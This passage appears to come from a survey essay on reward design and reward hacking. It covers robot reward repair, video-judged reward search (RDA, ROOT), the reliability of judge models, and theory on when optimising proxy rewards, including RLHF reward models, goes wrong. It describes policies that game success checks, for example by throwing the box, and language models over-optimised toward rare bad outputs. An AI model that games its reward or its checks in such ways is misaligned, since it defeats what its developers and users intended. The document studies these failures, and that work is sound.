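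A more extreme test started with the negative of a sensible hand-written reward. An ordinary learning algorithm trained on this reward alone failed, but with the residual added, the robot still learned to press the button every time. The residual takes the starting reward's value as an input, so it could learn that low values were good. On the door-unlocking task, the robot also learned something when starting from the negated reward, but it learned more slowly than with no starting reward.

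Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got much worse results when they tried the residual method in their tomato world. The first policy went straight to the sprinkler. The method compared only rollouts from this policy, and the best of these happened to pass a few tomatoes on the way. It raised the reward for those tomatoes but never collected data from the rest of the grid, so it couldn't correct the reward there. The researchers suspect that the method did well on robot tasks because the starting rewards for those tasks already led to real progress.

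### Keeping the old task while adding a preference

A change that is too large can damage the parts of a reward that the user still wants. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk et al., 2025) trained a simulated robot to close a drawer, then used 200 synthetic comparisons to adapt its reward to a preference for closing it from the right. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole reward network, produced a reward that was high for only a narrow range of behaviour. A robot trained on this reward avoided the left side but might push the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. *FLoRA* calls this loss of the original task catastrophic reward forgetting.

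Their method freezes the old network and learns a small correction to each layer, which is the product of two narrow matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, it learns 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536. They report that the method's combined reward for the original task and the new preference was 19% higher on average than that of the methods they compared it to.

A combined reward has the same weakness as an outdated success check, because a robot that does the old task perfectly and ignores the new preference can still score well. Marta and colleagues also plotted the two parts of the reward separately, so readers can see whether the robot adopted the new preference.

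### When closeness is a virtue

All three methods are evidence for small edits when the old goal is still mostly right. PBRR and the residual method correct a flawed reward for a task that stays the same, and FLoRA adds a preference about how to do the old task. The robot never has to abandon its old goal for a new one in the main experiments. The negated reward comes closest, but there the robot could use thousands of comparisons based on the correct goal.

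Some requests to a robot keep the old goal, and others replace it. Keeping the old goal was the faithful response to the complaint "no, get it to the center". "Move to the right, one target's width" replaces the goal, so a new reward with nearly the same effects as the old one doesn't capture the request. Other parts of the old reward may still need to be kept, such as a speed limit from an earlier remark.

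A small edit to the old reward may be enough if the old policy already does most of what the user now wants. If the old policy fails completely at the new request, a high success rate after a tiny edit is a warning sign. Testing the old policy on the new check can show whether anything has changed.

The repair methods also depend on feedback that can contradict the reward. PBRR corrects the reward when a judge prefers a rollout that the reward ranks lower. A success check copied from the old reward can't provide such feedback, because it always counts a ball at the centre of the target as a success, even when the user has asked for the ball to be somewhere else.

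## Reaching the goal in a way the user did not ask for

When a benchmark supplies the success check, a reward can't score well by keeping an old goal, but the robot may still reach the right goal in the wrong way. Someone who asks a robot to push a box across a room cares about the outcome (where the box ends up) and may also care about the manner (how it gets there). A check based only on the box's final position can't distinguish a gentle push from a throw, however strict its tolerance.

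Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent (RDA) to correct behaviour that reaches the goal in a way the user did not ask for. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, each with components for the subtasks. After a policy has trained on each reward, GPT-5 uses images from three rollouts and the values of the reward components to score every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The next round starts from the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, then revises the reward code. The search lasts five rounds.

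For comparison, the researchers ran Eureka with the same model, instructions and training budget, but gave it only success rates and reward statistics. They measured success with each benchmark's own check. To score each policy's alignment with the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate five videos of the policy, four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
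|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the hand-written rewards on humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08, but the results for the individual tasks average to the figures in the table.)

On the tabletop tasks, RDA's lead in success comes from a single task, plugging in a charger, where it succeeded 67% of the time and Eureka never did. Without that task, Eureka is slightly ahead on success, at 0.95 to 0.92. In one RDA rollout, the robot carried the charger to the socket and then hovered in front of it. GPT-5 concluded that the reward levelled off near the opening, so pushing further added little reward. A later version of the reward added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. Video feedback can therefore make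 a reward easier to optimise as well as better aligned.

Only two of Eureka's 16 tasks clearly show high success achieved in a poor manner: lifting a peg upright (success 1.00, alignment 0.46) and delivering a package (0.95 and 0.29). Such cases may be rare because the tabletop instructions specify little about how to do the task. For example, the charger instruction is just to pick up the charger and insert it.

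### Delivering the package

In the package task, a humanoid robot has to move a box to a target about two metres away. The box is 0.8 metres wide but weighs only about 2.6 kilograms. HumanoidBench, the task's benchmark, has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own for the task. Their instruction is to walk to the box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to the target without losing posture.

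The success check passes when the box's centre is within 0.1 metres of the target as seen from above, regardless of the box's height, its speed or the position of the robot's hands. Eureka's policy threw or kicked the box, and a thrown box can count as delivered while it is still in the air because the run ends as soon as the check passes.

RDA's robot at first pushed the box by leaning its torso on it. Lee and colleagues report full success for this stage of the search but an alignment score of only 0.30, which later revisions raised to 0.68. The paper is inconsistent about when the robot reached full success, giving it as after the second round in the text but after the first in a caption. If the text is right, the 0.30 may belong to an earlier policy that did not always deliver the box, and the low score would then partly reflect those failures. The rollout in the appendix fits this reading,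 because it ends with the robot crouched against the box, which has stopped just short of the target.

Whether leaning was wrong depends on the wording of the instruction. The paper prints a shorter version beside the same example, telling the robot to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push. This version doesn't mention hands, so a robot that leans on the package satisfies it.

GPT-5 blamed the leaning on rewards for forward motion that outweighed the reward for hand contact. The first reward function averaged the contact scores of the two hands and used the result to scale two small speed terms, but the robot earned its reward for bringing the box closer whatever its hands were doing. The revision made both forward motion and progress depend on the worse-placed hand. In simplified form, the new lines are:

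```python
both_hands = min(left_hand, right_hand)
forward_reward = forward_speed_score * both_hands
progress_reward = closeness_to_target * both_hands
```

The score for each hand is

$$c = \frac{e^{-5d}}{1 + e^{10p}}$$

where *d* is the hand's distance in metres from the centre of the box's rear face, and *p* is its position along the direction of the push, measured from the middle of the box and negative behind it. If one hand is on the rear face 0.1 metres from its centre and the other is a metre away, their average score is about 0.30, but the lower score is under 0.01. A robot that pushes with its torso and leaves one hand hanging now earns almost nothing for moving the box.

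Although this quantity is named "contact" in the code, it measures only nearness. A robot that holds both palms close to the box while pushing with its torso still earns the reward. The score also favours hands placed close together, since a hand 0.2 metres from the centre scores only 0.36. The new reward therefore encourages particular ways of moving the box that nobody asked for.

Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the package and charger tasks, to find out which ones made the difference. Letting training continue from the previous round's best policy raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the analysis of rollouts raised it to 0.82, and splitting the instruction into subtasks raised it to 0.84.

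### Checking the alignment scores

GPT-5 chose RDA's rewards by watching rollouts, and GPT-4.1 scored the final policies in much the same way. Lee and colleagues used a different model for the final scores to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same faults. The search would not select against such a fault, and the final score would not reflect it. On the humanoid tasks, each system did better on the kind of measure that guided its search, with RDA ahead on alignment and Eureka on success. This is not a problem if GPT-4.1 judges alignment accurately, but the researchers report no human ratings to check that.

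The alignment score also measures both how the robot acts and whether it succeeds, because GPT-4.1 must consider whether the robot performed the right actions in the right order and whether it completed the goal. The two highest ratings require the goal to be met, so a robot that does everything properly but narrowly fails should get no more than 3 out of 5.

RDA's result on the basketball task, in which the robot had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket, is hard to reconcile with this rubric. RDA's policies got a perfect alignment score of 1.00 but a success rate of 0.00. The benchmark's check might have missed successful throws, but Lee and colleagues say the rewards for catching discouraged the robot from learning to throw, so the judge model's score was probably wrong. Without this task, RDA's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

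Some of the reported scores are also too low for the scale Lee and colleagues describe. They say they divided the average rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score. But the hand-written reward for the package task scores 0.08 in the text and 0.04 in the appendix, and the hand-written rewards for three other tasks score 0.00. Lee and colleagues may have subtracted 1 from each rating and divided by 4, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

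Even that doesn't fully explain the numbers. All 64 alignment scores for individual tasks match multiples of 1/24, rounded to two decimals. Averaging six ratings per score on the rescaled version would produce this pattern, but the paper describes 60 ratings, which would allow steps ten times finer. The researchers may have used fewer ratings or combined them before averaging.

Changing the scale would change the size of RDA's advantage over Eureka, but not which method comes first. Lee and colleagues report that RDA's alignment on the humanoid tasks was 49% higher than Eureka's. If they subtracted 1 from each rating and divided by 4, the average ratings were about 3.8 and 2.9 out of 5. Dividing those ratings by 5, the method the paper describes, would make the advantage 32%.

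The word "solve" also obscures whether a policy did the task in the way the user asked. The *RDA* project page says that only its system solved package delivery, although Eureka's policies passed the benchmark's check 95% of the time. That claim makes sense only if solving the task includes doing it in the requested way.

### Trots, canters and crab-crawls

A user who asks for a particular gait mostly cares about how the robot moves. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) studied requests like this, such as asking a four-legged robot to trot. Trotting means moving diagonally opposite legs together. A robot that drags its hind legs and pulls itself along with the front ones can earn a high reward for forward motion without trotting.

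Their system, ROOT, records every reward it has tried and what happened in training and on video. One language-model agent proposes which earlier reward to revise and how, another criticises the proposal, and a third decides. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watches the resulting rollouts. The researchers tested ROOT on seven tasks with four kinds of simulated robot. Two tasks required only fast forward movement, and the others required a trot, a pace, a canter, a crab-like sideways crawl and a spider-like creep.

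Three judge models that were not used in the search rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5. The researchers also calculated gait accuracy from the simulator's data, independently of the judges. The table gives both scores for two of the gaits. Language2Reward and LAPP are older systems that use language models to design rewards. LAPP learns its reward from a language model's comparisons of rollouts.

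| System | Trot: judge models (out of 5) | Trot: accuracy | Canter: judge models (out of 5) | Canter: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 3.61 | 70.5% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 2.78 | 0.8% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% | 3.50 | 19.1% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 2.72 | 67.8% |
| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% | 2.22 | 1.4% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% | 3.22 | 70.8% |

On the trot, the judge models rated Language2Reward slightly above Text2Reward, although Language2Reward's accuracy was 68 percentage points lower. Its robot may still have been trotting, because the accuracy for this gait multiplies four scores, for staying upright, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. Four scores of 0.56 would give an accuracy of 9.8%, but so would a speed score of 0.098 with perfect scores on the other three. The judge models were not rating speed, so their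 ratings may have been right.

The canter is a better test because its accuracy is the share of stride cycles with the correct footfall pattern, weighted by survival. Eureka and Text2Reward got almost the same rating, but their accuracies were 0.8% and 67.8%. Whether Eureka's robot fell over or used the wrong gait, the ratings should have differed more.

Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that ratings from such models cannot establish correct coordination on their own. This also affects their main comparison, in which ROOT's average rating over all seven tasks is 4.14 and that of the highest-rated baseline, Language2Reward, is 3.56. Language2Reward received that average even though its accuracy was below 14% on the trot, the pace and the canter.

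People also compared pairs of videos, one from ROOT and one from another system, without knowing which was which. They chose the video that better matched the request or said they saw no clear difference. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT in 51–63% of pairs, depending on the task. This advantage is modest, given that some of the other systems had almost completely failed at the gait. The comparisons covered the canter, the crab-crawl and the spider-creep, but not the trot, so they don't show whether Language2Reward's trot would also have looked good to people.

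There is better evidence that video feedback improves the policy and not just its score from another judge model. On the same three gaits, the researchers ran the search without its record of past attempts, once with video feedback and once without. Video feedback raised average accuracy from 1.9% to 10.7%, and adding the record raised it to 51.2%. Because a program computes accuracy from the simulator's data, a policy can't raise it by looking convincing. However, the reported spread comes from repeated evaluations of the selected policies, not from repeated searches, so some of these gains may be due to luck.

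The researchers also ran the trotting policy on a real robot without further training. Sensors in the robot's feet confirmed that diagonal pairs of legs still moved together.

### How far people and models agree about robot videos

Several recent studies measured agreement on videos from world models, which generate footage of what a robot might do. The raters look for different faults from those in a trained policy, but they also have to judge robot behaviour by eye.

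Human raters often disagree with each other. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two raters gave exactly the same score in 53.6% of 8,093 judgements about whether movements were physically realistic. Agreement is higher on simpler questions. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked failures in 914 clips, and their agreement on whether there was a failure had a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips over 80 seconds. A judge model that disagrees with one person may therefore be no worse than a second person.

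Judge models can come close to human scores on average. *H2R-Bench* (2026) compared the averaged scores of its judge models with those of three human raters on 660 videos, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.88 on four measures. The scores of two of the models, Gemini and Qwen, correlated with each other at between 0.69 and 0.87. But a correlation doesn't reveal general leniency, because a judge model that always gives one point more than a person still correlates perfectly with that person. A set of videos with many obvious failures can also produce a high correlation, even if the model can't tell a good trot from a nearly good one.

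Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) gave three models the same prompt and used the two that agreed more closely as judges, but their agreement was only moderate.

### Would a better success check be enough?

An engineer might reply that the package task simply had a poor success check. A better one could require both palms to touch the box whenever it moves, limit its speed and wait until it comes to rest. This would reject leaning and throwing without a judge model. The gait results also support this reply. Trots and canters have definitions, and a program that counted footfalls distinguished between canters that the judge models rated almost equally.

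But someone usually has to see an unwanted way of reaching the goal before they think to rule it out. In the package example, the first reward gave credit for hand contact, but GPT-5 made contact a strict requirement only after seeing the robot push with its torso. Even the stricter code couldn't distinguish a hand touching the box from a hand near it. A person with a single request for a household robot is also unlikely to write several rules and test them for loopholes when they could watch a short video.

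Some ways of reaching a goal have no agreed definition. Sadikoglu and colleagues asked for a robot that crawls "sideways like a crab" with its body low and stable. Their accuracy measure, which they call a proxy, mainly tests whether legs on the same side move together. They argue that qualities like posture and style are often easier to recognise by eye than to write into a reward. The same difficulty applies to a success check. As evidence, they point out that people preferred ROOT on the crab-crawl and the spider-creep even though other systems had higher accuracy. Pooling the preferences across all the other systems weakens this evidence, because people may have preferred ROOT to the poor systems but still liked the most accurate one better.

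Recognition also has limits. Anyone can see that a robot has thrown a box, though few engineers would think to forbid it in advance. But a viewer watching a canter at normal speed may miss an error in the timing of the four feet, which a program can test exactly.

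## When optimising an imperfect reward still gives what was wanted

Most of the rewards described so far were imperfect, yet some still trained policies that people liked. Theoretical results on proxy rewards, which stand in for a true objective that is unknown or impractical to evaluate, give some idea of when to expect this. The encouraging results are mostly about small amounts of optimisation, whereas the discouraging ones are mostly about unlimited optimisation.

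### One step of improvement

A simple way to improve a policy is to run it many times, keep the rollouts that pass a success check, and train the policy to imitate the actions in them. Developers do this when they fine-tune a language model on its own best answers. Russo (2026) calls this method success conditioning, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* analyses what it achieves when the imitation is perfect.

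Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the old policy picks action *a* in state *s*. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the chance of success if the robot takes that action and then continues with the old policy, and let *V*(*s*) be the average of *Q* over the old policy's choices. The new policy is then

$$\pi_{+}(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

so an action that leads to success 10% more often than average becomes 10% more common. How much this helps depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures that with the action-influence, the squared ratio of the standard deviation of *Q* to its mean:

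$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{Stdev}_{a \sim \pi_0}\,Q(s,a)}{\text{Mean}_{a \sim \pi_0}\,Q(s,a)}\right)^2$$

Taking the next action from the new policy provably raises the chance of success by a proportion exactly equal to the action-influence. Suppose a policy picks two actions equally often, and they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The action-influence is 0.0001, so the success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the way to always picking the better action. The reward has the right goal, so its alignment is perfect, but its optimisability with this method is poor.

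Now suppose that a proxy check decides which rollouts to imitate. Let $\tilde{Q}$ and $\tilde{I}$ be the same quantities for the proxy. The gain in true success is then

$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from the faithful reward}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{I}(s)}{I(s)}} \;\times\; \text{Corr}_{a \sim \pi_0}\!\left(Q(s,a),\, \tilde{Q}(s,a)\right)$$

The correlation is the alignment term. It is 1 if the proxy and the true objective agree perfectly on which actions are better than average, and negative if they tend to disagree. If the proxy has nine times the action-influence of the faithful reward and a correlation of 0.5, the relative gain is √9 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the proxy improves true success 1.5 times as much as the faithful reward does.

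For example, suppose the ball robot chooses at random between eight ways of pushing. The user would accept the result 55% of the time for four of them and 45% of the time for the other four. A proxy check passes four pushes 65% of the time and the other four 35% of the time, but one of the better pushes is in its 35% group and one of the worse pushes is in its 65% group. One optimisation step with the user's own criterion raises true success from 50% to 50.5%, while one step with the proxy raises it to 50.75%. The proxy step helps more, despite the two misplaced pushes, because the proxy's two pass rates differ by 30 percentage points, while the user's acceptance rates differ by only 10.

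Russo also suggests estimating the improvement without new rollouts by measuring how far the policy has moved, as the average squared relative change in its action probabilities. With a faithful reward, this movement equals the proportional gain, but with a proxy it equals the proxy's own action-influence. In the example, the proxy moves the policy nine times as far as the faithful reward does but produces 1.5 times the gain, so a large movement is evidence of optimisability but not of alignment.

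The formula covers a single step in one state and ignores errors from limited data and imperfect imitation. If the correlation is at least zero in every state, the argument Russo uses for faithful rewards also applies, so the policy's overall success rate cannot fall. If the correlation is negative, a sharper proxy does more harm.

Imitating successful actions can make the best action rarer if the success check is too strict. Russo considers 100 actions, of which one reliably returns about 0.9 and the others average 0.5 but vary widely between 0 and 1. If success means a return above 0.8, the reliable action passes about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%. If success means a return above 0.98, those rates fall to about 5% and 9%, so imitation favours the erratic actions.

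### The same proxy, optimised all the way

Each step changes which actions the policy takes, and the correlation can change with them. If the ball robot repeats success conditioning, the faithful reward overtakes the proxy at the fifth step. In the long run, optimising the faithful reward gives a success rate of 55%, while optimising the proxy gives 52.5% because one of the four pushes it rewards most is a bad one. In this example the proxy only falls behind the faithful reward, but further optimisation can also leave a policy worse than it was at the start.

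Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a language model has three possible outputs. Acceptability is the probability that an output is what users want. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature, such as a style that raters liked for no good reason.

| Output | Original probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
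|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the original model's outputs, the reward correlates strongly with acceptability (about 0.88), but output 3, the worst of the three, has the highest reward.

Gans analyses the usual form of RLHF, which raises the expected reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The best policy under this objective gives each output *z* a probability proportional to

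$$\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\lambda}$$

so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. Gans gives the acceptability at the two extremes, and the rest of the table follows from the formula.

| λ | Probability of output 3 | Expected reward | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
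| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Optimisation first removes output 2, which has by far the lowest reward, and acceptability improves. Once output 2 is almost gone, the choice is mainly between outputs 1 and 3, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. As 1/λ increases, expected acceptability changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and acceptability under the current policy. The covariance starts positive, reaches zero at about λ = 0.035 and is negative for smaller λ. The figure of 0.88 was correct for the original model but not for the trained model.

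The expected reward rises steadily down the table, from 0.62 to 0.64, while acceptability falls by more than half. An engineer who watched only the reward would see a small improvement. Gans proves that if the reward were equal to acceptability, no amount of optimisation could make the model less acceptable on average than the original.

### Why a low test error is not enough

When developers learn a reward from data, they usually test it on fresh examples from the same source. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) examines whether a low error on this test means that a policy trained on the reward will have low regret. The paper's term for low error with high regret is "error-regret mismatch".

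Lukas (2025), a co-author, defines a safe data distribution in a summary of the paper. A distribution *D* is safe, for a chosen error ε and regret *L*, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to an optimal policy with regret below *L*. The error is the average gap between the learned and the true reward on the test data, as a share of the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

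The good news is that if the data include every combination of state and action with some positive probability, a small enough ε makes them safe. It is sufficient that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

The condition is hard to meet because of the minimum, which is the share of the data held by the rarest combination. For a task with a million combinations, all equally common in the data, and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error has to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, even when the other terms are as favourable as possible. Lukas and his co-authors show that this error limit is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof would not relax it much.

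For any fixed error ε, a dataset is unsafe if some bad policy stays among states and actions that make up less than ε of the data. Many realistic datasets meet this condition. Suppose a reward model for the ball robot is trained on videos of pushes, and one video in 200 shows the robot slamming the ball against the table's edge. The model scores every other push perfectly but rates slamming, which should get the lowest score, slightly above the best push. Its average error is about 0.5% of the reward range, and a test on new videos from the same source would show the same error. The best policy for this reward slams the ball every time and has the highest possible regret.

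The test is accurate for the pushes in the data, but training produces a robot that makes different pushes, and the test had almost no examples of those. Collecting more videos from the same source makes the error estimate more precise, but slamming remains just as rare in the data. In some tasks no dataset is safe, because if ε is 1% and there are at least 100 bad policies with no behaviour in common, the behaviour of at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less.

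A penalty for departing from the original policy doesn't remove the problem. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to score refusals of dangerous requests highly, but whose training data contained almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. The KL penalty for always giving an answer whose original probability is *p* is λ ln(1/*p*), or about 14λ for a one-in-a-million answer. If the reward model overrates the answer by enough to outweigh this penalty, giving it becomes the best choice. Overrating such a rare answer hardly affects the reward model's test results. The paper proves that RLHF is unsafe in this sense whenever every prompt has at least one bad answer that the original model gives rarely enough.

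### Proxies that can never mislead

One response is to look for proxies that are safe to optimise by any amount. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. They found that almost no useful proxy meets this standard. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

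The driving reward from Muslimani and colleagues (10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked, −50 for a crash) shows why. Suppose the true value of a crash is −100. Both rewards rank the three outcomes identically. But a policy that drives safely with probability *p* and otherwise crashes beats staying parked under the reward if *p* is above 83%, and under the true values only if *p* is above 91%. Any policy between these figures is a counterexample. To remove them all, the parked car has to sit at exactly the same point between a crash and a safe drive under both rewards, which makes one reward a rescaled version of the other. (Potential-based shaping is still allowed in longer tasks, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.)

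The condition is much easier to meet when the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies. If the car can only drive safely, stay parked or crash, the driving reward is unhackable.

Unhackability is demanding because it applies to every pair of policies, including pairs that nobody would end up choosing between. The driving reward is hackable, yet its best policy is the safe drive, so training that succeeds completely gives the passenger what they wanted. A hackable proxy may therefore be harmless in practice. Still, the definition implies that we can't omit the less important terms from a reward and assume that improving the rest can do no harm.

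### Rewarding a step on the way

The driving reward has faults, but its optimal policy is still the right one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe the opposite case, where a reward has only one small fault but its optimal policy is the worst possible. The fault is that the reward treats an instrumental goal, which matters only because it leads to something else, as valuable in itself.

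The environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can move to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or go on to a terminal goal with a large reward *M*, after which it returns to the common state.

Imagine a robot that searches for a ball, holds it, and drops it in a bin. Suppose a full cycle takes 100 steps on average, with one step for holding and one for the drop, and *M* is 200. The designer gives a reward of *M*/20, or 10, for holding a ball instead of a penalty of 1.

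| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Put each ball in the bin | 1.99 | 2.10 |
| Hold the first ball forever | −1 | 10 |

The robot can collect the reward of 10 at every step, but it can earn the 200 only once every 100 steps. With these rewards, holding the ball is the better policy under the proxy whenever a cycle takes more than 21 steps. Holding the ball also gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

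Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for this environment. Their proxies mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward expected from it. However small the share of value in the mixture, the optimal policy for the proxy is the worst possible one if *M* is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

Dense rewards can still succeed, even though they often reward intermediate steps. Potential-based shaping does this without trapping the agent, but a bonus given at every step can trap it. A bonus for opening empty boxes did help in Singh and colleagues' experiment, but the designers had searched for the reward that gave the best fitness within a limited lifetime, so they would not have selected a bonus that trapped the agent.

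Learned rewards can have the same fault. When Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards they see in it. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, the learned reward partly reflects those expectations. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns each state's value instead of its reward. In their three-state world, optimising the learned reward again gives the worst policy.

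The theorem about slight mixing applies only to that world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. A deadline can remove the second condition. For example, if each run ended after the ball robot had held a ball for five steps, the robot would earn at most 50 from holding the ball, less than the 200 for putting it away.

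### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These negative results show that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. A dataset counts as unsafe if at least one reward model with low error leads to a bad policy, even if no real training method would learn that model. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is unclear how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. The reward model that errs only on slamming was constructed for convenience. A real one might generalise from other violent pushes and score slamming correctly, or it might make many small errors that matter less.

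The results also mostly concern the best policy for a reward, which training seldom finds. An algorithm that never learns to hold the ball without dropping it will avoid the ball robot's failure. This safety is weak because it depends on the algorithm's limits. A better algorithm or more training could produce a worse policy from the same reward, as in the lower rows of Gans's table, so satisfactory behaviour after modest training is little evidence of what the reward would produce after more.

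A high average correlation with the intended reward does not make a reward safe to optimise. In Gans's example, a correlation of 0.88 was compatible with both a large improvement and a collapse. The outcome depends on whether the reward overrates some behaviour that training can reach, and on how hard training pushes towards it. Experiments have measured this in language models, but it cannot be worked out from the theory alone.

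### Optimising less

Gans recommends a larger λ when a developer has to build preferences into the model and the reward may be wrong. This works well in the three-output example, where λ = 0.035 gives the highest acceptability that this kind of training can reach. But finding that value requires some measure of acceptability other than the reward. The expected reward is 0.62 at λ = 0.035 and 0.63 at λ = 0.005, so a developer couldn't tell from the reward that the second model is far worse. A larger λ also gives up some of the improvement when the reward is good.

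Another option is to leave the model unchanged and choose between its outputs. Gans favours this when users' objectives differ or change, because a model trained hard for one set of priorities may rarely produce outputs that suit another. This does not protect against a bad reward. If someone draws four outputs from the original three-output model and keeps the one with the highest reward, expected acceptability is 0.84. With 100 draws it is 0.47, because output 3 is then almost always among them.

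### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to build the caution into the training objective. They start from a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) that is less demanding than unhackability. It assumes a reference policy, such as the one in use before training, and a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is *ρ* on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

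Many different true rewards are compatible with a given proxy and a given correlation. Liu and colleagues train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. Put both rewards on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let *m* be the new policy's average proxy reward. Then

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

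where χ² measures how much more or less often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy did. It becomes very large when the new policy often does things that were rare before. Their method maximises the right-hand side.

For Gans's three outputs, with the original model as the reference policy, the formula guarantees an acceptability of at least 0.85 for always giving output 1, and the true value is 0.90. For always giving output 3, it guarantees only 0.40, which is also the true value. A system that compared these two policies by their guarantees would choose output 1, even though output 3 has the higher reward. Only an assumed correlation above 0.999 would change that choice, so a rough estimate of the correlation is good enough here.

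Liu and colleagues tested the new method on a language-model task and on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used. They compared it with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which subtracts a simpler penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The new method had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. For traffic and pandemics, they also scored fixed policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. The new method's results were higher on average and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

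The first comparison favours the new method, since the method was trained to maximise worst-case return. The second is more informative, but its rewards still come from the family that the method assumes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

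A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy already does. The correlation doesn't restrict the true reward in regions the reference policy never visits, so the true reward could be arbitrarily bad there. In the evaluation, Liu and colleagues excluded rollouts that entered such regions and separately reported how often policies visited them.

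Suppose a robot's old policy always pushes the ball to the centre of the target, and the user now wants it 0.20 metres to the right. The old policy's rollouts contain no examples of what the user wants, so a method that stays close to them will keep the ball near the centre. Limited optimisation and robust training can prevent a roughly correct reward from doing damage, but they can't correct a reward that still specifies the old goal.

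## The same gap in language models

A robot's success rate measures how well training worked, but it can fail to show that the reward has the wrong goal. Developers of language models usually score a reward model by how often it agrees with people about which of two responses is better. This measures the reward model's alignment, but not how well it will train a policy.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

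A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that gives each response a score. Developers fit it to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, this means minimising the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\right)$$

This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

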